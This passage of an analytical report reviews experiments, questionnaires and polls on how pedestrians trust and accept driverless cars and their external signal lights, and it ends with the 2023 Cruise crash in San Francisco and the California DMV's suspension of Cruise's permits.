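The average with the false light was still below the middle of the scale, so people were hesitant. The light also wasn't clearly wrong when the video stopped. The vehicle was 11 metres away and travelling at 30 kilometres an hour, and it could still have stopped three metres short by braking at about 4.3 metres per second squared, only slightly harder than the yielding vehicles did. Some participants may have assumed it would still stop. Movement is also hard to judge in a small video. The researchers report excluding 29 people who hadn't noticed any change in the vehicles' movement, or weren't sure that they had.

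An experiment by Dey and colleagues with a real car had the opposite result. According to Lau and colleagues, when the display contradicted the car's movement, participants based their willingness to cross mostly on the movement. Movement is much easier to see on a real street than on a laptop, which would explain some of the difference. In the Leeds simulator, which falls somewhere between a laptop and a real street, roughly two-thirds of people held back.

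The first experiment on overtrust in these displays seems at first to support Dey and colleagues. Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, put 18 people aged 18 to 80 on a virtual street, where a display on the car's grille showed either a green person (the car will stop) or a yellow hand (it won't). Everyone had 12 encounters. For nine people, the display was wrong in the ninth encounter. Some of them saw a green person on a car that drove on, and the others saw a yellow hand on a car that stopped.

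All nine waited, including those who saw the green person. Those who saw the yellow hand followed it even though the car had stopped completely in front of them, which delayed them only a little. But the two errors alternated between participants, so only four or five people can have seen the green person, which was the dangerous error. If each of them had a 36% chance of stepping out, as in Leeds, there would still be an 11% to 17% chance that none did, so the experiment is too small to contradict the Leeds result.

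Holländer and colleagues also conclude that a single malfunction severely affects how safe people feel and how much confidence they have in the car, but their statistical comparison doesn't show this. Over all 12 encounters, the group that saw a malfunction gave higher average ratings than the other group, both for safety (4.31 against 3.88 out of 5) and for confidence in the car (4.01 against 3.56). The better evidence is that all the ratings in the malfunction group dropped sharply in the ninth encounter and were back up in the tenth.

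At the end, the researchers asked whether the car had behaved as expected. Seven of the nine people who had seen a mismatch between the display and the car's behavior said yes. Holländer and colleagues see this as a possible sign of overtrust, consistent with old findings that people are poor at monitoring automatic systems. Alternatively, participants may have been judging all 12 encounters together, 11 of which had gone as expected.

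### Trust after a malfunction

Trust usually comes back quickly, as it did in Leeds and in Holländer and colleagues' experiment. Hensch and colleagues report that trust fell only temporarily after one malfunction in an experiment that Faas, Kraus and colleagues published in 2021 as *Calibrating Pedestrians' Trust in Automated Vehicles*.

Some of this recovery in trust is reasonable, not just forgetfulness. By the rule of succession, one false signal after 18 true ones should lower a person's estimate of how often the light is right from 95% to 19/21, or about 90%, and six more true signals should raise it to 93%. As a judgement of the light's accuracy, a trust rating of 2 out of 10 is therefore an overreaction, and the later, higher ratings are closer to the truth. A false signal should teach people that they can't step out on the light alone, which was just as true when they trusted it completely.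 Trust ratings don't capture whether people have learned this, but stepping out later does, and both Leeds groups did so.

Hensch and colleagues tested the effect of repeated malfunctions. At Chemnitz University of Technology, 19 people aged 18 to 40 and 17 people aged 65 or over watched videos of a car driving through a car park at 15 kilometres an hour, and imagined that they wanted to walk across an empty parking space. A light in the windscreen glowed steadily when the car was driving itself, and made a sweeping movement when the car was going to let the pedestrian go first. The researchers explained both signals but didn't mention that they could fail.

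Participants rated their trust on a 7-point scale before the trials, after 18 trials in which the light was always right, and after another 18 in which it was wrong six times. Average trust rose from 4.75 to 5.32, then fell to 4.04. People also felt less safe (4.22 out of 7, down from 5.69) and said they paid slightly more attention to the light. The light was wrong in a third of these later trials, so an average trust rating near the middle of the scale seems about right, if anything slightly high.

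Older participants trusted the light more than younger ones throughout (5.17 against 4.29 on average), and their ratings of its usefulness fell less after the malfunctions. Hensch and colleagues call this a tendency towards overreliance, and they worry about it because older pedestrians react more slowly and are more likely to be badly hurt. The worry is sensible, but the evidence for overreliance is thin. The older group's trust did not fall significantly less than the younger group's. Participants pressed a key when they would no longer cross, but the researchers report only ratings, so we don't know whether the older people would have walked in front of the car more often.

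The two malfunctions in this study were also quite different. In one, the car gave the sweeping signal and then drove past the space, which put nobody in danger. In the other, it turned into the space without the signal. The turn indicator came on only with the sweeping light, so this car apparently also turned without indicating, which would make anyone trust it less.

### Cars that show how sure they are

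One way to deal with wrong signals is to design the display so that pedestrians can tell when something is amiss. *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Faas, Kraus and colleagues took this approach. Their car had one light to show that it was driving itself and another to show that it intended to yield. If the first was on and the second stayed off, the pedestrian could conclude that the car had not seen her or had misjudged what she was going to do. This helps when a car fails to notice somebody, but not when the yielding light itself is wrong, as in the Leeds error.

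Luo and colleagues went further and had the car display its confidence. Their 26 participants, aged 18 to 34, crossed a virtual two-lane street at night. In two conditions, a screen on the front of the car showed the words "Pedestrian Detected" and a percentage, either 90% or 20%. In the other two, the car's movement conveyed uncertainty. It slowed, sped up again and then stopped, all more abruptly when its confidence was supposed to be low. In every condition, the car projected a green zebra crossing on the road once it stopped. The researchers did not explain any of this beforehand.

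People trusted the car more and felt safer when it used a screen than when it moved hesitantly. They also did so when it expressed high confidence rather than low. Luo and colleagues conclude that communicating uncertainty explicitly raises trust. The experiment can't show that, because it didn't include a car that stopped without expressing any uncertainty. People may have preferred the screen because the cars with one braked smoothly while the others lurched.

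The study also can't show whether the percentages helped anyone match their trust to the car's reliability, because the car stopped every time, whatever the screen showed. Someone who trusted a car showing 20% less than one showing 90% was responding sensibly to the number but was wrong about the car. Testing this would require cars that stop about as often as their displays indicate, and a check of whether people are more cautious around the ones that stop less often.

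The interviews suggest that this would be difficult. Seven people thought the number was the car's confidence or certainty, six thought it was the car's accuracy in detecting them, and four thought it was the battery level. Twelve said they would trust a car more if it communicated its uncertainty, eight would trust it less, and four would trust it more only if the number was high. One said that "even 95% or 85% confidence feels insecure".

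By the arithmetic on the previous pages, that person was right. If 95% means that one car in 20 drives on, nobody should walk in front of a car showing that number. A pedestrian needs something like 99.9999%, and no one can tell that apart from 99.9% at a glance. A percentage could still be useful as a warning, since 20% clearly means wait, but a red light would be a simpler way to give the same warning.

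### Warning people about the signal's limits

Most of these researchers recommend education. Kaleefathullah and colleagues want pedestrians to learn that a display may be meant for another pedestrian or for a crossing further along. Holländer and colleagues want people to be trained in reading the displays and to remember that technology can fail. Luo and colleagues report that Faas, Kraus and colleagues would also teach people to spot malfunctions. This differs from the lesson at Toyota Stadium, which covered what a display meant but not what it couldn't do.

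Telling pedestrians that the light can be wrong could well lower their trust in the car. In Leeds, the people who learned this most clearly ended up trusting the car less than before. They had been frightened, and a leaflet would presumably also lower trust, but by less. Pedestrians may also start to doubt other parts of the car, such as the brakes. Holländer and colleagues asked separately about trust in the display and confidence in the car, and both fell when the display failed.

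But a warning may protect trust when something does go wrong. Hensch and colleagues cite a driving-simulator study by Beggiato and Krems, in which drivers' acceptance of adaptive cruise control dropped sharply when it failed in ways they hadn't been told about. *Effect of Visualization of Pedestrian Intention Recognition* describes another simulator experiment, by Kraus and colleagues, in which trust fell after a malfunction if the system was opaque but not if it was highly transparent. Both studies are about drivers, but if pedestrians react similarly, a company that explains its signals' limits would lose a little trust at the start and less after the first bad incident.

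The more awkward problem is that checking whether the car is slowing takes time. At the Braunschweig test track, people set off about a second sooner with the pulsing light, which is one of the main practical arguments for having such lights. Pedestrians who have learned to check before stepping out lose much of that head start. Teaching them to check therefore makes the light safe but less useful, and leaves it mostly as reassurance. In *Effects of Novel eHMIs on Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions*, a thesis based on five experiments, Eisele (2025) reaches the compatible view that displays should complement speed and distance as cues, not replace them. Eisele also found that exposure to displays can change how people behave around ordinary cars, so a lesson would have to cover cars without lights too.

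Companies could also reduce how much pedestrians need to be taught by wiring the signal light to the brakes, like rear brake lights, so that it couldn't come on while the car kept its speed. The light could still mislead someone if the car was slowing for a reason other than letting them cross. Kaleefathullah and colleagues also expect automatic emergency braking to make a misleading signal less harmful, depending on how early the car detects a pedestrian stepping out.

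None of the pedestrian experiments here compared people who had been warned about false signals with people who hadn't. The Leeds design would suit this comparison. Half the participants would read on the consent form that a car with its signal lit might be stopping for someone else. The researchers would compare how many people in each group were on the road at the first false signal, and how much each group trusted the car before and after it. If the warning cut the share of people on the road from 36% to 18%, the experiment would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

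## Does trust at the crossing lead to acceptance?

Most of the experiments so far measure how much participants trust the car or whether they step off the kerb. Support for driverless cars on public roads is a more settled opinion that 20 minutes at a crossing may not change, so researchers have mostly studied it with questionnaires and surveys.

### What the acceptance questionnaires measure

An early questionnaire for pedestrians comes from Deb, Strawderman and colleagues (2017), in *Development and Validation of a Questionnaire to Assess Pedestrian Receptivity*. They put 16 statements to 482 Americans online, covering attitude, social norms, trust, compatibility and how well the cars work. When the researchers looked at which answers went together, they found three groups instead of five:

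- safety, or whether the cars can operate safely on public roads
- interaction, or how confident people feel about crossing in front of them
- compatibility, or how well the cars fit into the existing transport system

Trust did not form a group of its own, and none of the groups is about understanding the cars. The groups also vary between samples. When two French teams later re-tested the questionnaire, one recovered all five original themes and the other found positive attitude, social norms and compatibility, according to Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025) in *Development and validation of the Automated Vehicle Acceptance Questionnaire for Pedestrians (AVAQ-P)*.

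Nordhoff and colleagues, from Delft University of Technology and the German Aerospace Center, wrote a newer questionnaire based on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's idea that people satisfy basic needs, such as safety, before higher ones, such as esteem. Its statements covered safety, trust, usefulness, comfort, other people's opinions and mental well-being. In 2023, 136 people in Germany rated the statements from 1 to 7, watched videos of a driverless car with a light band in a shared space, and rated them again.

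The researchers then dropped statements whose answers weren't consistent with one another, which left four main predictors of acceptance. The table shows standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0.29 means that a person who scores one standard deviation higher on that predictor, and the same on the others, should score 0.29 standard deviations higher on acceptance.

| | Before the videos | After the videos |
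|---|---|---|
| Expected benefits (easier, safer, more pleasant walking) | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Affinity for technology | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Approval by people close to them | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Expecting the car to detect them and stop | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Together with age and gender, these predictors account for 52% of the variation in acceptance before the videos and 67% after. Nordhoff and colleagues suggest that experience of the cars strengthened the links. A simpler explanation is that people answer more consistently the second time they see the same questions in one sitting. The model also fails two of the three standards of fit the researchers adopted, so the exact coefficients deserve little weight.

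Acceptance here means agreeing with "I plan to share the road with automated vehicles in the future" and a near-identical statement with "intend". The researchers adapted these from questions about planning to buy or use a car, which makes them odd for pedestrians. A driver can decide whether to buy a car, but a pedestrian can't decide whether robotaxis will use her street. Someone who would like to ban them could still truthfully say that she expects to share the road with them.

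The final model also leaves out trust. Answers to "I would trust the automated vehicle" correlated with answers about comfort and convenience, and the statement did not make the final list. As for understanding, the researchers did not treat communication as a separate need because they considered it part of all the others. The closest their questionnaire comes to measuring a mental model is the expectation that the car will detect you and stop, which had the weakest link to acceptance among the four needs.

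The videos accidentally tested the link between expecting a car to recognise you and intending to share the road with it. Half of the cars in them did not yield, and afterwards people's expectation that a car would recognise them fell from 5.83 to 5.51 out of 7. Their intention to share the road barely changed (4.74 before, 4.76 after). But if the coefficient of 0.19 is right, a drop in expectation of that size should lower intention by only about 0.07 points, too little for a study of 136 people to detect. If the link is that weak, a company would have to change pedestrians' beliefs a great deal to change their acceptance noticeably.

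### Understanding, safety and trust in one model

Motamedi, Marcus and Pitts (2025), in *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation*, did ask about understanding. Their 212 respondents, mostly Americans with little experience of driverless cars, watched a two-minute introductory video and rated statements on a 5-point scale. The study measured felt understanding, meaning how well respondents believed they could understand and interact with the cars.

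The study used the theory of planned behaviour, a standard model in psychology. In this model, people intend to do something if they have a favourable attitude to it, feel in control of it and sense social pressure to do it. Motamedi and colleagues replaced social pressure with social information, meaning how much people take their cue from other pedestrians. Their measure of attitude is unusually useful because it covers whether people think the cars are a good idea and would improve the transport system, which is close to support for using them on public roads.

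The first two columns of the table are the paper's coefficients. The last column multiplies the coefficients along each route from a factor to the intention to cross, then adds the products. For felt understanding, the products are 0.110 × 0.647 through attitude, 0.203 × 0.242 through the sense of control and 0.052 × 0.115 through social information, which add up to about 0.13.

| | Attitude to the cars | Sense of control | Intention to cross, by all routes |
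|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safety | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Trust | 0.21 | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.17 |
| Compatibility | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Felt understanding | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

At face value, trust goes with a better opinion of the cars, felt understanding matters about half as much, and feeling safe matters far more than either. But the model treats understanding, trust and safety as if none of them affected the others. If understanding works by making people feel safe and trusting, as the chain from signal to acceptance implies, then holding safety and trust constant removes most of its effect. The simple correlation between felt understanding and attitude was 0.79, and the true effect could lie almost anywhere between 0.11 and that figure.

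The survey also can't clearly separate these feelings. Felt safety correlated at 0.81 with felt understanding and at 0.85 with trust. A common test requires each factor to be more closely tied to its own questions than to any other factor. Motamedi and colleagues report that their factors pass, but by the numbers in their tables, understanding and trust both narrowly fail. People seem to answer most of these questions according to whether they like driverless cars. That is probably also why the Delft trust statement didn't stand out from the statements about comfort.

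Another problem is the direction of causation. In the theory of planned behaviour, a person's general attitude to the cars affects whether she will cross in front of them. The claim about acceptance assumes the reverse, that trust at the crossing affects her opinion of the cars. Both fit the data equally well, because everyone answered all the questions at the same time.

### Uber's test cars in Pittsburgh

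Pittsburgh was one of the first cities where pedestrians could base their opinions of driverless cars on real ones. Uber began testing there in September 2016, with employees in the front seats ready to take over.

For *Bystander Interactions with Failing Vehicle Autonomy*, Steinfeld, Forlizzi and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed 32 pedestrians about driverless cars. The interviewers waited near intersections in nine parts of the city until a test car and a pedestrian were both there, then approached the pedestrian. This is a good way to find ordinary people because it doesn't rely on volunteers, who may come forward because they have strong opinions about the cars. However, the interviewers skipped anyone who seemed to be in a rush.

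Reig, Norman and colleagues (2018) report in *A field study of pedestrians and autonomous vehicles* that knowing what the technology is and how it might fit into everyday life helped people trust the cars. People who knew little tended to mistrust the cars and make up explanations for what they did. This supports the claim that understanding builds trust. But people who liked technology in general or had a good opinion of the company also tended to trust the cars more, and neither attitude requires knowing anything about how the cars behave.

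Some interviewees had what the researchers call an "innocent until proven guilty" attitude. They were willing to trust the cars until something went wrong, even without much understanding of them. This suggests that understanding is not strictly necessary for trust, though 32 interviews are too few to show how common this attitude is.

Steinfeld and colleagues also found that many people had misconceptions about the cars. They argue that lack of exposure can't explain the confusion, since the tests had been running for some time and a few interviewees had ridden in one of the cars. This is fair, but exposure to these cars taught people little, because a pedestrian saw a person in the driver's seat and couldn't tell whether that person or the software was driving.

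### The Bike Pittsburgh surveys

BikePGH, a local group that campaigns for cycling and walking, surveyed people in 2017 and again in 2019. *AV Survey Results 2017* (2017) covers 1,119 responses, 321 from donor-members and 798 from a version open to the public. *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019) covers 795 responses.

| | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Had met a test car while walking | 46% | 61% |
| Had met a test car while cycling | 35% | 53% |
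| Followed news about the cars to a large or moderate extent | 59% | 73% |
| Approved of Pittsburgh as a testing ground | no significant difference from 2019 | about 70% |

In 2019, 19% disapproved. The question was about testing on public roads, so it measures the kind of acceptance that matters to a city council, though it does not cover a taxi service.

Respondents felt considerably better informed in 2019 than in 2017 and felt they understood the technology better, but their approval seems to have stayed the same. In 2017 many found the cars' cautious driving disorienting, and one asked, "how do i know if AI sees me?" By 2019 respondents mostly described their encounters as unremarkable.

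This is only weak evidence against the claim, because approval was already high and the two samples differ. Nearly half of the 2019 respondents said they were BikePGH members, while 29% of the 2017 responses came through the members' survey. Members were more favourable to the tests in 2017, so their larger share in 2019 could have offset a fall in approval among other respondents.

BikePGH concluded more optimistically from the 2017 survey that people become more likely to accept the cars as they gain experience of them. Its evidence was that 16% of the public respondents who had cycled near a test car disapproved of the testing, compared with 20% of those who had not. With about 800 responses, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big roughly one time in seven. Among members, about 10% disapproved whether or not they had cycled near a test car.

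Even if the four-point gap reflects a real effect of experience, it is too small to show up over time. The share of people who had cycled near a car rose by 18 points, which should lower disapproval by only about 0.7 points (0.18 × 4).

Between the surveys, in March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking with a bicycle. In the 2019 survey, about 60% of respondents said her death had not changed their opinion of sharing the road with these cars, 37% said it had made their opinion more negative, and nearly 3% said more positive. Many still approved of the testing, and approval was about the same as in 2017.

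The written comments suggest that the crash hurt Uber's reputation more than that of driverless cars. Respondents accused Uber of blaming the victim and releasing misleading video, and several said their view of the company had changed but their view of driverless cars had not. Reig and colleagues had found before the crash that people's views were similarly tied to the brand, sometimes in Uber's favour. A company can therefore lose public support without pedestrians changing their minds about how its cars behave at a crossing.

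### Does knowledge lead to approval, or approval to knowledge?

The strongest Pittsburgh evidence for the claim comes from a later analysis, *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bedekar, 2025), which reports that people more familiar with the technology think the cars are safer. Bedekar recommends educating the public.

The paper describes more than 1,200 responses to a survey that the city's transport department ran in 2021. But its tables add up to 787 people, and the shares at each level of familiarity match those in the 2019 BikePGH survey to within a percentage point. The dataset that Bedekar cites also shares its title with BikePGH's *Autonomous Vehicle Survey of Bicyclists and Pedestrians in Pittsburgh*, which holds the 2017 and 2019 responses. The paper therefore almost certainly reuses the 2019 survey. The table combines Bedekar's figures for people with and without cars.

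| Familiarity with the technology | People | Average safety rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely familiar | 162 | 4.02 |
| Mostly familiar | 254 | 3.87 |
| Somewhat familiar | 303 | 3.52 |
| Not familiar at all | 68 | 2.84 |

The gap between top and bottom is large, at 1.2 points on a scale that spans only four. But people rated their own familiarity, so the ratings show how well they feel they understand the technology in general, rather than what a car will do when someone steps off the kerb.

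Reverse causation is a serious possibility here, since somebody who finds driverless cars creepy may read one alarming headline and stop there.

A general liking for technology could also produce both the familiarity and the high ratings. Suppose that people keen on technology rate the cars' safety at 4.5 on average and everyone else rates it at 2.5, regardless of what they know. Bedekar's top and bottom averages would then result if 76% of the extremely familiar people were keen and 17% of the unfamiliar ones were. That is a large difference, but not an implausible one when people rate their own familiarity with the technology behind self-driving cars. In both the Delft questionnaire and the Pittsburgh interviews, people who liked technology tended to accept or trust the cars more.

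The way BikePGH recruited people for the survey makes all this harder to judge. It used its email list, its website and a few news articles, and only 11% of the members it emailed in 2017 responded. People who had never met a driverless car and had no view about them probably didn't bother. Those who had never met one but did answer may have been unusually enthusiastic or unusually worried, and the survey doesn't show which, so the comparison between people with and without experience could be wrong in either direction.

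*Perceptions and expectations of autonomous vehicles* (Penmetsa, Adanu and colleagues) also analysed BikePGH data, and found that people who had encountered the cars expected significantly greater safety benefits from them. This agrees with BikePGH's own interpretation but does not independently confirm it, because the respondents are the same volunteers.

Interviewing the same people twice would help to settle the order. Let K be a person's knowledge of the cars and A her approval of them, measured now (1) and a year later (2). Researchers could then fit two equations:

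A₂ = a + b × A₁ + c × K₁

K₂ = d + e × K₁ + f × A₁

If c is clearly above zero, people who knew more at the start became more favourable than others who had started with the same opinion. If f is above zero, people who were more favourable at the start went on to learn more. Both could be true. A liking for technology could distort the results, so researchers would have to measure that as well, and an experiment that gave a lesson to randomly chosen people would be better evidence than either equation. Neither BikePGH survey followed the same people over time, so their data can't show whether knowledge or a favourable opinion came first.

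### Opinion in cities where robotaxis operate

San Francisco offers the best comparison over time. *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), by GrowSF, a local political group that endorses election candidates, reports two polls of the city's voters. Voters were asked whether they supported or opposed allowing fully driverless vehicles to operate on the city's roads and carry passengers.

| | September 2023 | July 2025 |
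|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 19% | 38% |
| Somewhat support | 25% | 29% |
| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 13% |
| Strongly oppose | 35% | 16% |

Total support rose from 44% to 67%. The 2025 poll had 802 respondents and a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the 23-point rise is far too big to be sampling error. It is also much larger than any change in the Pittsburgh surveys.

GrowSF attributes the rise to familiarity, reliability and the cars' safety record, which is plausible. But the polls surveyed different people each time and had no comparison city, so they can't separate the effect of living among robotaxis from a change in opinion that might have happened anywhere. The first poll, in 2023, was also taken after the cars had arrived in San Francisco and become controversial there. GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) partly attributes the earlier scepticism to high-profile incidents,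 particularly those involving Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, so some of the rise may be opinion recovering from those incidents.

The pollsters asked the 539 supporters to explain their view in their own words. The most common answers were:

- safer than human driving (30%)
- dependable or efficient service (18%)
- safer than ride-shares (16%)
- the way of the future (12%)
- convenient or available (9%)

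Understanding or predicting the cars is not among these reasons. The belief that the cars drive safely is part of a mental model, because it concerns what they will do, but it is very coarse, and a person could pick it up from the news without ever watching a car brake. Several of the other reasons, such as a dependable service and a ride safer than an Uber, matter mainly to passengers rather than pedestrians.

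A San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters in 2026 points the same way. Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars* reports that 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% were negative and 39% had mixed feelings. The wording differs too much from GrowSF's to show whether support has risen or fallen since 2025. Among moderates, 54% supported the cars and 10% opposed them, while among progressives 25% supported them and 30% opposed them. Both groups live in the same city with the same cars, so differences in what they have seen at crossings probably explain little of this gap.

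Robotaxis have operated in Los Angeles County for some time without winning most people over. In a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 residents between February and May 2026, most remained sceptical of the cars' safety, and only 5% had recently used one (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026).

*From Trial to Deployment* (2025) reports high trust and acceptance among people surveyed in Wuhan, where robotaxis have operated on a large scale since early 2024. Sixty percent of respondents had used one. The researchers think exposure to the service probably explains the result, but they surveyed people only once, so those who already trusted the cars may have been the ones who chose to ride. The survey also asked people for their views as travellers, and riding in a robotaxi teaches people different things from crossing in front of one.

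Acceptance can rise by one measure and fall by another, both in one person and across a country. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during 2026, while the number who would consider using it grew.

Wilson (2026), in *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*, reports on a Liaison Strategies poll in Toronto, which has no driverless service. Residents were willing to let Waymo test its cars in the city, but only with a human driver behind the wheel, and a majority opposed driverless rides. A light on the windscreen can replace a driver's wave to a pedestrian, but not the driver's ability to take the wheel when the software fails.

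## Why the public supports or opposes driverless cars

Pollsters usually ask people whether they would ride in a driverless car. They seldom ask about walking near one, and hardly ever ask whether people can tell what the car will do.

The most useful exception is Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car*. In February and March 2026, they asked 8,567 US adults how comfortable they would feel in four situations.

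| Situation | Somewhat or very comfortable |
|---|---|
| Riding alone in a driverless car | 24.7% |
| Driving alongside one | 24.5% |
| Walking or cycling near one | 22.0% |
| Sharing a ride in one with strangers | 16.1% |

People's comfort with walking near a driverless car differs from their comfort with riding in one by only 2.7 points. They should be much less comfortable walking near one if difficulty predicting the cars from the kerb were a large, separate source of unease. Most people seem to answer from a single general opinion of the cars, as they did in the pedestrian questionnaires. Comfort drops most for sharing a ride with strangers, which has nothing to do with how the car drives.

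About one in five respondents said they would be more willing to cross in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one. Millard-Ball expected pedestrians to develop this attitude, although what people say in a survey may differ from what they do in the street.

Other US polls from 2026 had similar results. When the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car, 7% said extremely or very comfortable, 16% somewhat comfortable, and 71% not too or not at all comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). In Los Angeles County, only 9% of respondents to the University of Southern California survey considered cars like Waymo's safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any form of transport (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*). The researchers could not tell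 whether people distrusted Waymo's technology or the way other drivers would react to it.

*More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Americans may be becoming more open to driverless cars, though many are not ready to give up driving completely. Small changes between polls are hard to interpret. Pew found that 5% of adults had ridden in a driverless car and Batur and Pendyala found 7%, but Gallup had already found 10% in October 2025. The share of people who have ever ridden in one can't have halved in four months, so the difference must come from the samples or the questions.

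In Britain, 73% of people are uneasy about driverless cars, the highest share in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*. In an earlier YouGov poll, the same share were uneasy about being a passenger in one, and two-thirds said they would be uncomfortable just driving in an area where the cars operate. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners are uncomfortable too, though they tend to believe that the cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. So some of the discomfort is about today's cars or something other than safety.

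The country people live in explains little of the variation in their attitudes to driverless cars. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) used 2024 surveys from 29 countries, in which 57% of people were uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Differences between countries accounted for only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes to driverless cars, robotic surgery and job losses from AI. The rest was between people living in the same country.

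### The reasons people give

The reason people give most often depends partly on which answers the pollster offers. In a British survey reported in GB News' *Motorists back away from self-driving cars*, nearly a quarter of respondents named safety as their biggest fear, followed by technical failures (18%), the lack of human control (17%), hacking (12%), insurance and liability (11%), ethical dilemmas in emergencies (10%) and cost (8%). These add up to about 100%, leaving no room for job losses. But *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that Britons fear job losses most. Opinion may have changed between the two surveys, but more likely the first did not list job losses as an answer.

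*Public anticipations of self-driving vehicles in the UK and US* analyses answers from 4,860 people in Britain and 1,890 in the United States to open questions about why driverless cars should or should not be developed. Safety was the most common theme, and people raised it more often as a worry than as a hope.

American surveys also put safety first, and YouGov found that 76% of Americans worry about it. In JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), an online survey of 2,898 US vehicle owners in April 2026, 60% cited personal safety, 58% the car's handling of emergencies, and 51% its performance in difficult conditions such as bad weather. A University of California San Diego study of 4,631 adults found that most also worried about job losses and many thought the cars could worsen income inequality, according to HealthDay's *Most Americans Say They Don't Trust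 Driverless Cars* (2026). The study used answers Pew collected in late 2021, before most people had seen a robotaxi.

Organised opponents give a wider range of reasons. IWGB's *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars* (2026), a petition from a British union, asks London's mayor to stop the cars because of jobs, safety, congestion and the profits that would go to technology companies. The union says London has 100,000 private hire drivers. London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses similar issues, with sections on road danger, congestion, accessibility, passenger safety, the emergency services and job losses.

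The table sorts these reasons by whether a pedestrian who understood the cars better at a crossing would have grounds to change her mind.

| Reason for opposition | Could understanding at the crossing change it? |
|---|---|
| The car might hit me | Yes, if she learns that it usually stops, but learning when it doesn't could make her more opposed |
| The car stops abruptly or blocks the road | Partly, since a clear reason for stopping is less annoying, but she would still have to wait |
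| The car might fail in bad weather or an emergency | Hardly, because she rarely sees either |
| Nobody is there to take over | No |
| Hackers, or disputes over who pays after a crash | No |
| Drivers will lose their jobs | No |
| More traffic, less public transport | No |
| Outsiders profit and residents have no say | No |

Based on the GB News figures, at most about 42% of respondents named a fear that better understanding of the car's behaviour could affect (safety or technical failure). Even this is an overestimate, because it includes people who fear being passengers in a crash.

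In a US poll reported in hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*, 32% said they would choose a human driver even if a robotaxi were cheaper and guaranteed to be safe. They were choosing for their own rides, though, and someone who prefers a human driver may be happy for others to take robotaxis.

People can also support driverless cars without thinking they are safe. FOX 4's *Poll* (2026) describes a June 2026 survey in Texas by the group Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States. Texans supported the idea of self-driving vehicles, but only 36% of respondents in Austin, 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston considered them safe. If more than half of the Houston respondents supported the idea, at least 28% of all Houston respondents did so without considering the cars safe.

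The absence of a driver worries researchers of pedestrian behaviour, but it also attracts some people. In Los Angeles County, 21% of women considered driverless services safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for rides with an Uber or Lyft driver.

### Passengers and pedestrians

People who have ridden in driverless cars like them much more than people who haven't. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, nearly 72% of riders would feel comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of non-riders. Riders were also about three times as likely to feel comfortable walking or cycling near the cars. That is roughly 58% of riders and 19% of non-riders, calculated from the 7% of adults who had ridden and the 22.0% of all adults who felt comfortable walking or cycling nearby.

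Riding may well reassure people, but riders were not a random sample. Adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those over 64, and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with some college education. People who were frightened of the cars probably seldom booked one. Even if riding caused the whole 39-point gap, getting another tenth of the population into robotaxis would raise the share who feel comfortable walking near them by only about four points (0.10 × 39).

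Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 people in China who had taken a robotaxi within the previous six months, and took 22 robotaxi trips themselves. The interviewees' trust was based on their own rides, on regulation and official oversight, and on the car's safety features. Some felt anxious about having less control, while others thought the cars were safer than human drivers because they drove cautiously and obeyed the law.

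The interviewees were all under 30 and had all chosen to ride in robotaxis. Most had first tried one because it was cheap, because a friend recommended it or out of curiosity. Those reasons don't apply to pedestrians, and safety features inside the cabin don't protect them. But pedestrians can see whether the cars drive cautiously and obey the law. Regulation probably matters more to them than to passengers, because they never agreed to deal with the cars and can't choose a different one. Several interviewees also worried about who would be accountable after an accident, and pedestrians have at least as much reason to worry about this.

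### The Cruise crash

Regulation can fail pedestrians, and companies can lose regulators' confidence, even when nobody at a crossing misunderstands what a car is doing. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres).

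Cruise explained why in the recall report it filed that November with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it tried to move the car out of the way of traffic. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change this. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is too rare for pedestrians to learn about the fault by watching the cars.

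On 24 October 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to test driverless cars and to offer them to the public. Its main stated grounds were that the cars were "not safe for the public's operation" and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information about its technology. The DMV left in place the permit to test with a safety driver, making much the same distinction as Toronto residents did in the Wilson report.

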